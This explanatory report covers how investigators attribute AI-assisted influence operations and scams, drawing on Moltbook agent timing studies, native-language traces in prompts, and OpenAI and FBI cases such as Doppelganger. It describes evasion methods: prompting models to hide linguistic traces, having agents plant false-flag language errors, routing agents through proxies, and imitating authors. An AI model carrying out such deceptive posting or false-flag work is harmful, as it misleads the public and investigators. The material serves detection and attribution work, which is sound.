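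People may also choose their hours to suit the target. China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, reported an official allegation that America's National Security Agency often began attacks on a Chinese timekeeping centre between late night and early morning, Beijing time. Midnight in Beijing is around midday in Washington, so these hours fit an American working day, but they also fit a decision to attack while the Chinese staff were asleep. Clock changes can sometimes help tell these explanations apart. Most American clocks move by an hour in March and November, and Chinese clocks don't, so activity that moves by an hour on those dates probably follows an American schedule.

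Finally, anyone can fake their hours, and agents make this much easier. A troll farm needs a night shift to post during another country's day, but a deployer can set agents to post at any hour with a line of instructions. Faking the hours of the human interventions is harder, because the deployer has to stay up late or queue every change in advance. An investigator should therefore give more weight to the timing of the 34 changes than to the timing of the agents' posts.

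### How regular are agents?

Software has its own timing patterns. OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents, has a scheduler called the heartbeat that starts the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, *Form Without Function*, 2026). Agents on Moltbook download part of that checklist from the site.

Agents that run on a fixed schedule can still have gaps in their activity. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes and recorded about 400 sessions per agent in a week, compared with the 504 that an unbroken schedule would have produced. When a session ran into a server or usage limit, the researchers restarted it by hand.

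*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to distinguish agents that post on a schedule from those that a person keeps prompting. It measures each agent's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours, give or take a few minutes, scores close to 0. The data cover 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks, and 9,838 agents had at least the five posts the method requires. Of these agents, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which the study interprets as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1.0, which it interprets as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% were in between.

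A high score needn't mean that a person was involved. Suppose a scheduler starts an agent exactly every half hour, and each time the agent sends five messages two seconds apart. Four of every five gaps last two seconds and the fifth lasts nearly half an hour. The coefficient of variation is about 2, so the method would label a regular machine as human-influenced. An investigator can avoid this error by grouping messages into sessions and measuring the gaps between the starts of sessions.

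Real agents do behave like this. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active Moltbook agents that were still running near the end of their 40-day dataset, and 99 of them had irregular timing, with a coefficient well above 0.7. The busiest had taken 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, too fast for any person. Across all 100 agents, 26% of the 545,833 gaps between actions were shorter than a second. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because *The Moltbook Illusion* counts only posts and Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments. Still, irregular timing isn't enough to show that a person was at the keyboard.

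*The Moltbook Illusion* relies on a shutdown of the site to validate its method. After a security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. The study concludes that human-influenced agents came back first, but elsewhere says that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. It also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although its start and end times are about 68 hours apart. The order of return may show only which owners were paying attention. The study had no agents whose control was already known, so nobody can calculate the method's false-positive rate.

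Agents can also appear to keep regular hours. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that the 20 most active agents in its Moltbook data were all more active at some hours than at others, and several packed most of their activity into windows of two to six hours. Short runs may explain some of this, since the study included agents that had been active for only a day. Another possible reason is that OpenClaw runs on its owner's machine, so an agent on a laptop stops when the owner closes the lid. In that case the agent's hours would reveal something about the owner's schedule, but an investigator would first have to establish where the agent ran.

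Bollinger and colleagues assess twelve traces that might help identify AI systems outside human control. They give a low detection value only to continuous activity at a non-human pace, because it is easy to mimic. Timing also does not show who chose the message, unless a reply comes too fast for anyone to have dictated it. An agent that posts exactly on schedule may be following detailed instructions from its owner, as *When Agents Talk* points out.

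### Shared schedules, failures and updates

Timing is more useful for the grouping claim. A schedule has an interval, such as 30 minutes, and a phase, which is the point in the cycle when it fires, such as seven minutes past each hour and half hour. A shared interval is weak class evidence because many deployers keep the default, but a shared phase is more specific, provided that unrelated agents don't end up with the same phase anyway.

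Commentators at the time were describing Moltbook agents as checking in about every four hours. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, tested whether the agents shared this rhythm. Eziz took 220,461 events from a continuous stretch of 63.5 hours and placed each one on a circle representing a four-hour cycle. If each event is an arrow from the centre to its place on the circle, the average arrow has length 0 when the events balance out around the cycle and length 1 when they all fall at the same point. The average arrow had length 0.0308. This differs from 0 by more than chance would explain (p = 5 × 10⁻⁶), but so small a difference was detectable only because there were so many events, and the shared rhythm was negligible in practice.

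Unrelated agents therefore don't seem to synchronise, probably because their owners start them at different moments. If two hundred persona accounts share a phase for several weeks, one scheduler may well be running them all. Fraud investigators could look for this on victims' phones, without records from a platform. If five people who have never met each receive unprompted "good morning" messages from different admirers, always at seven minutes past the hour, the admirers probably share a scheduler.

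*The Moltbook Illusion* describes a real group of this kind. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in its initial dataset, nearly all of them on one day. On the 877 posts where at least two of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. The paper concludes that one person controlled all four accounts, most likely with a script that worked through the posts in order. This is plausible, but the accounts' comments were not especially alike, and the paper acknowledges that there may have been several operators. Short gaps are also common on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median first comment arrived 55 seconds after the post. The 12-second gap would be more informative if compared with the typical gap between unrelated busy accounts.

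Accounts can also change their behaviour at the same time because of something that affects every account. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to date six changes and compared the agents' activity before and after each one. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. When it rewrote the heartbeat checklist around the beginning of March 2026, daily posts fell by 48%, though the data cover only a few days after the change. An investigator watching two hundred suspect accounts would have seen them all become less active at the same time, but unrelated accounts did too, so the drop would have been no reason to group the suspects.

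The same comparison is necessary when accounts stop together. If a model vendor has an outage, every agent that depends on it may stop, so stopping together is only class evidence. If the suspect accounts stop while the vendor's other customers remain active, the cause is more likely something only those accounts share, such as one server or one unpaid bill.

When a vendor replaces a model, the agents that use it may start writing longer messages or replying faster on the same day, even if they have different owners. A sudden change in only one group of accounts is better evidence of common control, because a deployer who runs an open-weight model on a private machine chooses when to update it.

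None of these patterns reveals a country, because a scheduler set to standard time runs at the same moment wherever its owner lives. The timing of repairs may reveal more. A server can fail at any hour, but if the agents can't restart themselves, they stay silent until somebody notices. One restart at 9:10 a.m. Beijing time means little, but if a dozen separate failures during the night all end shortly after nine on Beijing working days, the investigator can count those restarts, along with purchases and changes to instructions, as evidence of when a person was at work.

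## Reading the language

People who write in a foreign language usually carry over traces of their native one. Investigators use these traces to infer the native language of whoever wrote a post or scam message. The method depends on text that a person wrote, so it works much less well when a model does the writing. But the deployer still has to instruct the model, probably in a language they find easy.

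### How a first language shows

Russian, Chinese and Japanese have no equivalent of "a" and "the", so their native speakers tend to omit or misplace them in English. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* ("L1" means first language), Utami and Sasano (2026) found signs of this even in the abstracts of scientific papers. Japanese, Chinese and Korean authors used "a" and "the" less often than other groups, while French, German and Italian authors used more subordinate clauses.

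Some habits are subtler than grammatical mistakes. *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces* (Uluslu, Gales and colleagues, 2026) quotes a Hindi speaker who writes that "most of learners searches online method", which any teacher would correct. The same writer repeatedly opens sentences with "As we know", which is correct English but may reflect how South Asian schools teach essay writing. Literal translations of idioms also tend to escape correction, because each word is spelled correctly.

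Keyboards can also leave traces in the text. Someone used to a German layout may swap *y* and *z*, Chinese typing software can leave extra-wide commas in an English sentence, and many Russian speakers type a single closing bracket as a smile.

If two strangers receive the same story about a late wife and a daughter at boarding school, the accounts that sent it probably have something in common. But scam rings can copy or buy one another's scripts, so a shared story doesn't prove that a single ring runs the accounts. It is still a reason to compare their payment details.

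### What the wording can support

Programs can guess a writer's first language fairly well from unedited text. Uluslu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 450 English essays, 50 from each of nine language backgrounds, and it guessed 88.9% correctly. They had masked names and places so the model couldn't use them as clues. But the writers were still learning English, the essays were about 190 words long, and the model chose from a short list of languages. A social media comment is much shorter, and investigators don't have a list that is sure to include the right language.

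Even if investigators correctly identify a writer's language, it doesn't establish the writer's country or employer. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Most of its users wrote their ChatGPT prompts in Russian, but OpenAI traced parts of the activity to Armenia, Uruguay and Pakistan. The activity in Pakistan came from a contractor who prompted in English. An investigator who assumed from the Russian prompts that the Russian state was responsible would have looked for the sponsor in the wrong place.

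Linguists can sometimes go further and compare a disputed text with one suspect's known writing, which has exposed impostors. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists found that he put them in a different grammatical position from hers.

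### The International Burke Institute

The International Burke Institute presents itself as an expert community based in Israel. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* reported that a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely from Russia, had been promoting it. The users wrote their prompts in Russian and asked mostly for comments in English, which appeared on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn. They also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian.

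An article about Germany on the institute's website refers to "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call their government of social democrats, liberals and greens the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German speaker would be unlikely to use that word, so most likely somebody drafted the article in a Slavic language and a translation program treated the ordinary noun as a name. OpenAI found that its own models had not generated the site's articles.

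Other oddities point less clearly to one language. One of the site's reports calls Germany "she", which fits Russian, where the country's name is feminine, but it also fits French and old-fashioned English. A Telegram channel called American Observer, for which one of the ChatGPT users had made a logo, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". An American editor wouldn't have written that, but the phrase doesn't point to any particular language.

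Most of the site would have been useless for this kind of analysis. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. A program that looked for first-language traces in the copies would have analysed the English of the academics who wrote the originals. An investigator has to remove copied text first and concentrate on what the operation had to write itself, such as profile descriptions and "about us" pages.

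The prompts and the website come from different sources and agree, which makes them stronger evidence than two oddities on one page would be. But Israel has a large Russian-speaking population, and an institute there could have honest reasons to employ Russian speakers or hire a marketing firm in Russia. The instruction to hide Russian traces is harder to explain innocently, although a Russian who feared prejudice might also give it. OpenAI names no sponsor. It reports signs that a handful of real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, but says it can't determine how they relate to the users in Russia.

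The institute denies being part of a foreign operation. In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it said it publishes original research and credits its sources in full. The copied articles contradict that. So does the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, which reports that at least three of the council's current and former experts were on the institute's list and had never heard of it. This is good evidence of deception, but not of who was responsible.

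### English posts, Chinese prompts

The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" made no such slip in public, as far as anyone has reported. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that produced English comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted them on X next to links to real news stories. The ChatGPT users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. Readers on X saw only the English posts, so only OpenAI could see this evidence of the users' first language.

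The choice of script can contradict a cover story. In a case OpenAI called "Silver Lining Playbook", users drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, whereas people in Hong Kong typically write Traditional ones. That fits operators in mainland China, but it also fits mainlanders who had moved to Hong Kong, or people from Singapore, which uses Simplified characters too.

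Vocabulary can further narrow down who the users are. In the June report, users behind a second group of accounts, "Tech and Tariffs", asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and police incidents, in terms that people in China's public security system use. One user called the accounts he ran a "water army", a common Chinese term for paid or coordinated commenters. OpenAI still couldn't establish which institution the users belonged to. It was more specific about Data Center Bandwagon, which it said was likely run by a social media team at a private technology company with provincial government clients. The published report doesn't explain how OpenAI reached this conclusion, but the users had also asked ChatGPT to edit their work reports, which would be much better evidence than the script they typed in.

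The direction of translation also matters. An investigator can learn who the audience is from a request to translate Chinese into English, and who has to read the result from a request to translate English into Chinese. One of the users who promoted the Burke Institute repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of posts in other languages from a dozen Telegram channels, presumably because somebody needed to read them. In "No Bell", a campaign about African politics, the user mostly prompted in English but sometimes pasted in Russian corrections and attributed them to a manager, so the log contained traces of two people, one of whom gave the other orders.

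The weakness of all this evidence is that outsiders have to trust the vendor's description of it. OpenAI published a few phrases from the prompts but not the logs. If a deployer runs an open-weight model privately, there is no vendor to ask.

### Scams and their translators

Bad English used to be a warning sign of fraud, but OpenAI notes that scammers now use ChatGPT partly to sound less foreign. In a February 2026 case that OpenAI called "False Witness", a ring very likely based in Cambodia posed as American law firms that recovered money for fraud victims. The ring used ChatGPT mostly for translation. The scammers pasted in messages from victims, then asked for replies in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. A victim who looked for grammatical mistakes, such as a missing "the", would have found nothing suspicious. The scammers were less careful about facts a local could check.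 The firms had no bar licences, and some of their street addresses don't seem to exist.

"Date Bait", also very likely run from Cambodia, used a fake dating service to defraud Indonesian men. An automated chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where human staff using ChatGPT took over. Victims saw messages in Indonesian, but the scammers' prompts asked ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. The scammers also had ChatGPT write status reports on each victim, and one user who asked for tax advice gave his occupation as "scammer".

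The languages therefore showed that Chinese speakers were in charge, which no victim could have seen. OpenAI says the case fits public reporting on Chinese-led scam compounds in Cambodia. But the supervisors needed a translator only to talk to their Indonesian workers. If agents replaced those workers, the daily messages would disappear, and a supervisor might leave just one set of instructions in Chinese.

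### What survives a rewrite

Uluslu and colleagues tested how much evidence of a writer's first language remains after editing. They edited the same 450 essays in several ways and asked GPT-4o to guess the language again after each edit. Random guessing among the nine languages would be right about 11% of the time.

| Treatment of the essay | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| A person corrected only the grammar and spelling | 85.1% |
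| A specialised program did the same | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini corrected the grammar and could rephrase | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the whole essay | 28.7% |

Correcting the mistakes made little difference, so most of the signal must come from phrasing and how a writer builds an argument. The Hindi speaker's "As we know" remained after every correction, and GPT-4o kept guessing Hindi. After the paraphrase removed most of these habits, GPT-4o guessed Chinese.

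GPT-4o's wrong guesses about paraphrased essays tended to be Spanish, while those of a second model, Qwen3.6-Plus, tended to be Chinese. An investigator who ran a Russian operation's polished posts through Qwen might therefore get a "Chinese" result because of the model's bias. Suppose a classifier labels as Spanish 48% of paraphrased essays by Spanish speakers, as GPT-4o did, and 30% of everyone else's (an invented figure). A "Spanish" label would then be only 1.6 times as likely for a Spanish speaker as for anyone else.

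Utami and Sasano studied more skilled writers by training classifiers on paper abstracts from eight language groups, counting American and British English separately. They tested the classifiers on 1,200 other abstracts from three periods, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when a classifier assigns texts to the wrong group or misses texts that belong to a group. One classifier scored 0.73 on papers up to 2015, 0.64 on papers from 2016 to 2022, and 0.62 on papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT was widely used, perhaps because researchers had started using better machine translation, although the topics and authors also changed. When Utami and Sasano had language models rewrite the abstracts, scores fell to between 0.34 and 0.57.

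Rewriting also pushed texts towards American English. Among the oldest abstracts, one classifier recognised 56% of the British ones before GPT-4o rewrote them and only 11% afterwards. An operation posing as American can therefore get part of its disguise by asking a model to improve its text.

After GPT-4o's rewriting, the classifier was still most reliable on Chinese, and 84–92% of its "Chinese" answers were correct. But one in eight texts in the test was by Chinese authors, and the answers would be less reliable where such texts are rarer. On the oldest papers, the classifier found 53% of the rewritten Chinese texts and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the others. At those rates, 10,000 texts of which 100 were by Chinese authors would produce about 53 correct flags and 68 false ones.

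Attribution was easier in both studies because a person had written each text before a model processed it, so traces of the writer's language could survive. An agent that composes a post from a one-line brief has no foreign writer's draft to work from.

### When an agent writes everything

Mistakes about local life still occur, but investigators may learn more from them about the model than about the deployer. If an agent posing as a resident of Lomé puts a market on the wrong street, a local can tell that the persona is false, but not whether the deployer is in Moscow or Lomé, because the model supplied the street. Investigators learn more from a mistake in something that people gave the agent. In late 2025, for example, accounts attacking the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi used a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", then switched to a version with the same meaning in more natural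 Japanese. The first version also appeared in a status report that a user with links to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to polish. The awkward Japanese alone could have come from any foreigner, but the report connected the hashtag to a particular user.

Omissions can be informative too. The Tech and Tariffs users asked for cartoons about American trade policy that showed President Trump but neither China nor its leader, Xi Jinping. A reader with fifty such cartoons might notice that only one side's leader ever appeared. But the model could also cause an agent's omissions. Chinese models often avoid topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive, and they would do so whether the user was a Chinese ministry or IntelEye, the Israeli firm that used DeepSeek.

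Software that posts a model's output without checking it sometimes publishes a refusal or an opening line such as "Here are five comments from angry voters." Such a leak is good evidence that software wrote the post, and it may reveal part of the model's instructions. If an account claiming to be a student in Ohio posts a refusal in Persian, the request may have been written in Persian, since models often answer in the language of the request. But a refusal doesn't identify who is behind the account, and a person can type one as a joke.

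Operators try to remove smaller signs of AI writing. The No Bell user sometimes told ChatGPT to avoid long dashes, and one Ghanaian news site published an article whose dashes had been deleted, leaving a garbled sentence. Both suggest that someone wanted to hide the use of AI, but many students do that too. Identifying which model wrote a text is a separate problem.

Personas that share a hidden brief are easier to group together than to trace to their source. In "Fish Food", a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, produced seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. Without the prompt, an investigator could only have noticed that the tweets were alike. Agents run by unrelated deployers can also sound alike, so shared arbitrary details are better evidence of a common brief. If thirty personas posing as mothers in different states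 all say that electricity prices rose by 23%, when every newspaper reported 32%, they probably got the number from one brief.

The deployer may also want to know how the campaign is going. Agents can write thousands of posts in flawless English, but a progress report is only useful in a language the deployer reads. If investigators get hold of one, they should treat it as a contact point, like a payment or a change to the instructions.

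### Why agents make false clues cheap

A model given simple instructions still has difficulty posing as a specific person. Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o samples of real people's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite another text in each person's style. Six verification methods mostly rejected the results, and elaborate prompts worked no better than a single sentence. One reason may be that people repeat themselves more than models do. But the test used only one source text for each kind of writing, and some of the methods may just have detected that a machine wrote the imitations. In that case, they might also reject a genuine email that its author had polished with a model.

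Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, asked six newer models to imitate 100 writers of product reviews. Most failed. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it had copied whole sentences and phrases from the samples, and an investigator who has the originals can check for this. More determined attackers do better, and Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which attacks with open models hid the real author in up to 92% of attempts and passed the text off as somebody else's in up to 78%.

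Neither experiment tested the imitation of a nationality, which is probably easier than imitating an individual. A forger who wants to frame a particular Russian has to reproduce that person's habits, but dropping a few articles and translating an idiom too literally may be enough to suggest that some Russian wrote a post, since investigators look for these signs. A troll farm faking this across ten thousand posts would need staff who knew the typical mistakes and made them consistently. A deployer can ask agents for them in one sentence, and can ask a second group of accounts for mistakes typical of Chinese speakers to confuse investigators further.

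Prompts are harder to fake convincingly, but only because operators don't usually expect anyone else to read them. Now that OpenAI publishes what it finds, a deployer could translate every instruction into Russian before sending it. Faking months of Russian summaries, corrections from a manager and questions about tax would take more effort.

*Svetofor* is probably a real mistake. A forger would have had to rely on somebody noticing one word in one article on an obscure website, and the people promoting that website were trying to hide that they were Russian. But a forger using agents could plant a different mistake of this kind in each of a thousand articles, and an investigator would need to find only one.

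## Linking accounts and infrastructure

The companies that provide an operation's accounts, websites and servers usually keep records. Investigators compare these records to find details shared by supposedly unrelated accounts. Sometimes one of those details also belongs to a real person or company. Agents need accounts and servers as much as people do, so automation removes less of this evidence than of the evidence from working hours or language. But the remaining evidence leads investigators to a supplier more often than to the deployer.

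### How one account leads to another

A website's owner rents its domain name from a company called a registrar, which records the customer's contact details and payments. The domain points to a server, and the server's hosting company keeps its own customer records. Hosting companies often put thousands of unrelated sites on one server, so a shared server is often only weak evidence that two sites have the same owner. It is stronger evidence if a single customer rents the whole server.

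Account codes in the pages themselves can also link sites to each other. Site owners add these codes to count visitors or earn money from advertising, and each code identifies the owner's account with the analytics or advertising company. If two sites carry the same code, the same account holder probably runs both. However, someone who copies a site may copy this code too, so a fake newspaper site might carry the real newspaper's code.

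Platforms and email providers hold details that outsiders can't see, including the IP address of each login, device identifiers, and the account's recovery email or phone number. They also hold data from cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. If cookies connect two accounts, somebody has probably opened both in the same browser.

Most of these details only link accounts to each other. They lead to a person when someone has also used the same detail outside the operation, such as a telephone number given on an official form or a browser also used to open a work email account.

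### Doppelganger

Doppelganger is a Russian influence operation that, since 2022, has copied real newspapers' websites and filled the copies with articles opposing support for Ukraine. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) sets out the FBI's evidence for seizing 32 of its domains. The FBI had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

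The FBI began with registrars' records on the fake newspapers, which led it to four personas it called Kethorn, Kamcopec, Kaspartill and Anguillet. Their contact details were apparently false. Kamcopec, for example, used the same email address with two registrars but gave each a different name, postal address and telephone number. All four personas had rented domains that imitated the German magazine Der Spiegel. This justified comparing them further, although unrelated forgers might well choose the same famous magazine.

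The FBI linked the personas more firmly through their payments. Their cryptocurrency payments to two registrars came from one cluster of wallets, and the money in those wallets came from a man the affidavit calls Konstantin. He had shown Russian identity documents to a cryptocurrency exchange. When American investigators interviewed him in March 2024, he said he moved money for people he had no direct contact with and didn't know where the money came from. If that was true, he was a supplier with other customers, and his involvement alone couldn't show that the personas belonged together.

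The login addresses led to more suppliers. Some belonged to rented servers, which the personas had reached through other rented servers. The security company Spur had linked others to criminals who break into devices and sell access to them. The FBI considered this layering typical of state-sanctioned activity. That seems too strong, because the operators had used a ready-made script that a careful scammer could also use. The FBI also noted that most logins roughly matched Moscow business hours, but Kamcopec rented some domains as early as 4:22 a.m. Moscow time.

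Doppelganger also ran sites that posed as new, independent news outlets. Five personas logged in to their accounts with the registrar Namecheap through the same server in Estonia, and on at least four occasions two or more of them used it at about the same time. The FBI reasoned that only people with the renter's permission can use a private server, so all five must have been part of the operation. But it had inferred from these personas' frequent use of the server that Doppelganger rented it, so the argument is partly circular. If a reseller had rented the server and sold access to it, the personas might have had only that supplier in common.

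The cookies are better evidence. OpenAI's records showed that five email accounts connected to Doppelganger had registered for the company's services. Cookies linked one of them to 37 other email accounts, nearly all named after Doppelganger's sites. A shared server could not easily explain this link, because a reseller's customers would normally use separate browsers.

Two email accounts linked news brands to individual people. The account of one brand, Journalisten Freikorps, shared cookies with the email address of an employee of the Social Design Agency, a public relations company in Moscow. The account behind another, Reliable Recent News, had a recovery telephone number that matched the one a Russian woman had given on American visa applications. A defence lawyer would certainly question the dates in the second case. According to the affidavit, she registered the site's domain with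 that email address in June 2022, but the email account dates from July 2023. She may have updated the contact details later, or one of the dates may be a mistake.

These links supported the claim about the organisation and pointed to at least one person, but they couldn't show who had ordered the work. The FBI relied on the Social Design Agency's internal files for that. At least 27 translation invoices listed files whose names appeared to match headlines on the fake sites. Notes kept by the agency's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, on at least 20 meetings at the Russian Presidential Administration included officials' instructions and reactions to the work.

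Outsiders could have found only a small part of this. The French government agency Viginum noticed that the administrator's login page of a site called War on Fakes redirected to a domain connected with Reliable Recent News. Most of the other links depended on legal demands to registrars, hosting companies, Google and OpenAI. Companies can partly make up for outsiders' limited access by publishing what they find. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that the company connected an influence operation it had disrupted, "A2Z", to another one because Anthropic had published its findings on the second.

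### Scam sites that look alike

Scam rings also need many sites because banks, browsers and registrars keep blocking them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a group of fake investment platforms that targeted people in East Africa and Asia. The websites and mobile apps had a consistent design. The domains were registered mainly in Singapore, mostly through lenient registrars, under fake names that followed the same patterns. The sites used free security certificates and hid their real locations behind a public cloud service. Unit 42 attributed the whole group to a single actor.

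Some of these clues are much weaker than others. Lenient registrars and free certificates appeal to almost any fraudster. A shared design isn't conclusive either, because designs are for sale. Netcraft's *Online investment scams* reports hundreds of templates for such platforms, some on otherwise legitimate marketplaces. DomainTools found that a campaign impersonating several hundred financial advisers, each with a separate domain, relied on a small set of templates. Many of the fake sites came from a service that offered pirated website designs.

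The invented names used to register the domains are probably Unit 42's best evidence. Someone who buys a template has no obvious reason to register a domain under the same kinds of names as the other buyers. But the seller might also register the domains for the buyers. BrokersView (2026) described a network in which scammers had bought ready-made trading sites, tools for managing victims and material for deceiving them. The researchers it cited concluded that the network wasn't a single ring.

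Internal business records can establish whether apparently separate brands belong to the same operation. *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network* (Farran and Lozovsky, 2025) reports that dozens of apparently competing brokers shared staff and spreadsheets. But Which?'s *Scam Empire*, about the same investigation, describes two separate call-centre operations with similar scripts, training materials and supplier contracts. One employed about 85 people in Tbilisi, and the other at least 480 across Israel and four European countries. If a victim of each had compared calls, they might have wrongly concluded that the same company had called them both.

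### When people slip

An operator can hide an internet address behind a virtual private network (VPN), which passes the connection through another computer. The address stays hidden only while the VPN is switched on.

Guccifer 2.0 was a persona that claimed to be a lone hacker and took credit for giving WikiLeaks emails stolen from America's Democratic National Committee. According to The Parallax's *For want of a VPN, Guccifer 2.0 was lost*, outside researchers identified the persona's VPN service in 2016 but could trace the user no further than the service's own IP address in France. *'Lone DNC Hacker' Guccifer 2.0 Slipped Up* (Ackerman and Poulsen, March 2018) reported that American investigators got further because the user once logged in without switching on the VPN (quoted in emptywheel's *The Daily Beast Guccifer Scoop and Those GRU Officers Sanctioned Last Week*, 2018). The login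 left a Moscow IP address in an American social media company's records, and investigators reportedly used it to identify an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

The story rests on an anonymous source, and Vice pointed out that nobody had explained how investigators linked the address to a person. An address can identify a headquarters, but many people may work there. The lapse alone is therefore better evidence that the organisation was involved than that a particular officer was.

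A VPN may fail to hide its user's location. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed an influence operation that it called Bogus Bylines. Its operators used seven fake Western journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets. They wrote their prompts in Persian and used VPNs (Moise, 2026, *ChatGPT, folosit într-o campanie de propagandă iraniană*). One persona, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be an American freelance writer, but X's public transparency label listed the account as connected through a "West Asia android app", and Instagram's placed it in Iran (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*).

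X's wording suggests that the company checked the app as well as the internet address. An app can reveal a phone's region settings or which national app store the app came from, and a VPN doesn't necessarily change either. Unlike Guccifer 2.0's address, the labels were visible to anyone, including an editor who had received an article from Hoskins. But outsiders can't check how a platform determined a location, and a label might be wrong or out of date if somebody bought the account or took the phone abroad.

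CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* mentions such labels "in at least one case", so the labels may not have exposed all seven personas. According to Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media*, OpenAI couldn't say who was behind the operation or whether they had government ties, though the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm. Together, the prompts and labels support attributing the operation to actors based in Iran, which is the least precise of the four grades Smith and colleagues use.

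### When agents run the accounts

People who run accounts by hand have to remember to turn on their VPN every time they log in. If they forget once in a thousand logins (an invented figure) and each login is independent, the chance of at least one lapse over 5,000 logins is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A harness can instead send every connection through a proxy, a computer that passes on traffic and hides where it came from. If the deployer sets this up correctly, the proxy hides every login equally well.

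But if the deployer makes a mistake, the harness repeats it in every account. For instance, if a proxy subscription runs out, the software might connect directly, and two hundred persona accounts that had appeared to be in two hundred different towns would then share one address. This would be excellent evidence that the accounts belonged together, but it would count as only one observation of location, because all two hundred would have exposed the same machine.

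That machine may also be in a country the deployer has never visited. Guccifer 2.0's lapse reportedly exposed the place where a person was working, whereas an agent's lapse usually exposes the server it runs on. Unless the deployer has left the agent's control panel open to the internet, investigators need the hosting company to tell them who pays for the server and who logs in to manage it. A person may still forget to use a VPN when logging in, but has far fewer chances to. If the deployer logs in 40 times and forgets at the same rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one lapse is only about 4%.

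Some operators are already automating account management. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users linked to China who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social media platforms. A mistake in such code would affect every account that used it, even though the code isn't an autonomous agent.

| Link | What it joins | How it can reach a person | What changes when agents run the operation |
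|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registration | Sites with the same customer details | The customer gave a real name or payment card | An agent can invent new details for each site, though its model may favour certain names |
| Private server | Sites or accounts that use the machine | The hosting company knows who pays or logs in | Very little, since agents have to run somewhere |
| Analytics or advertising code | Sites that report to one account | The analytics or advertising company knows the account holder | An agent may copy one code into every site it builds |
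| Recovery email or telephone number | Accounts with the same recovery details | Someone also uses the number or address privately | The deployer may rent numbers in bulk to receive verification codes |
| Cookies and device identifiers | Accounts opened in one browser or on one phone | The same device also opened a personal or work account | The harness can give each account its own browser, or give them all copies of one |
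| Login address | Accounts that share a connection | The address belongs to a home or office | A lapse usually exposes a rented server |

Transparency labels would probably change too, because an agent that posts through a browser on a server has no phone app for a platform to examine. A deployer could give the agent a simulated phone and choose its region, and the label would then show that region. If the deployer forgot to change the region, every account might get the same incorrect or revealing label.

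### Suppliers with many customers

Automation can repeat a supplier's mistakes as well as a deployer's. RedVDS rented Windows servers to criminals. According to Microsoft's *Inside RedVDS* (2026), it created them by repeatedly copying one virtual machine without changing its identity. Every RedVDS server that Microsoft identified therefore had the same computer name, WIN-BUNS25TD77J, whereas legitimate cloud companies give each machine a random one. RedVDS had many unrelated customers, so an investigator who found this name behind fifty scams could link them to the same supplier but not to a single ring.

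A legitimate product can also make unrelated operators look like one. Sophos' *Malicious use of virtual machine infrastructure* traced a set of repeated computer names to Windows copies that came with a widely used tool for managing servers. The researchers tested this by renting a server from a hosting company that used the tool, and it automatically received the same kind of name. Other investigators can use the same test to check whether a feature comes with a product. If it does, every customer has it, so it is only class evidence. The same applies to an agent framework's default settings, where a mistake could make hundreds of unrelated deployers look like one.

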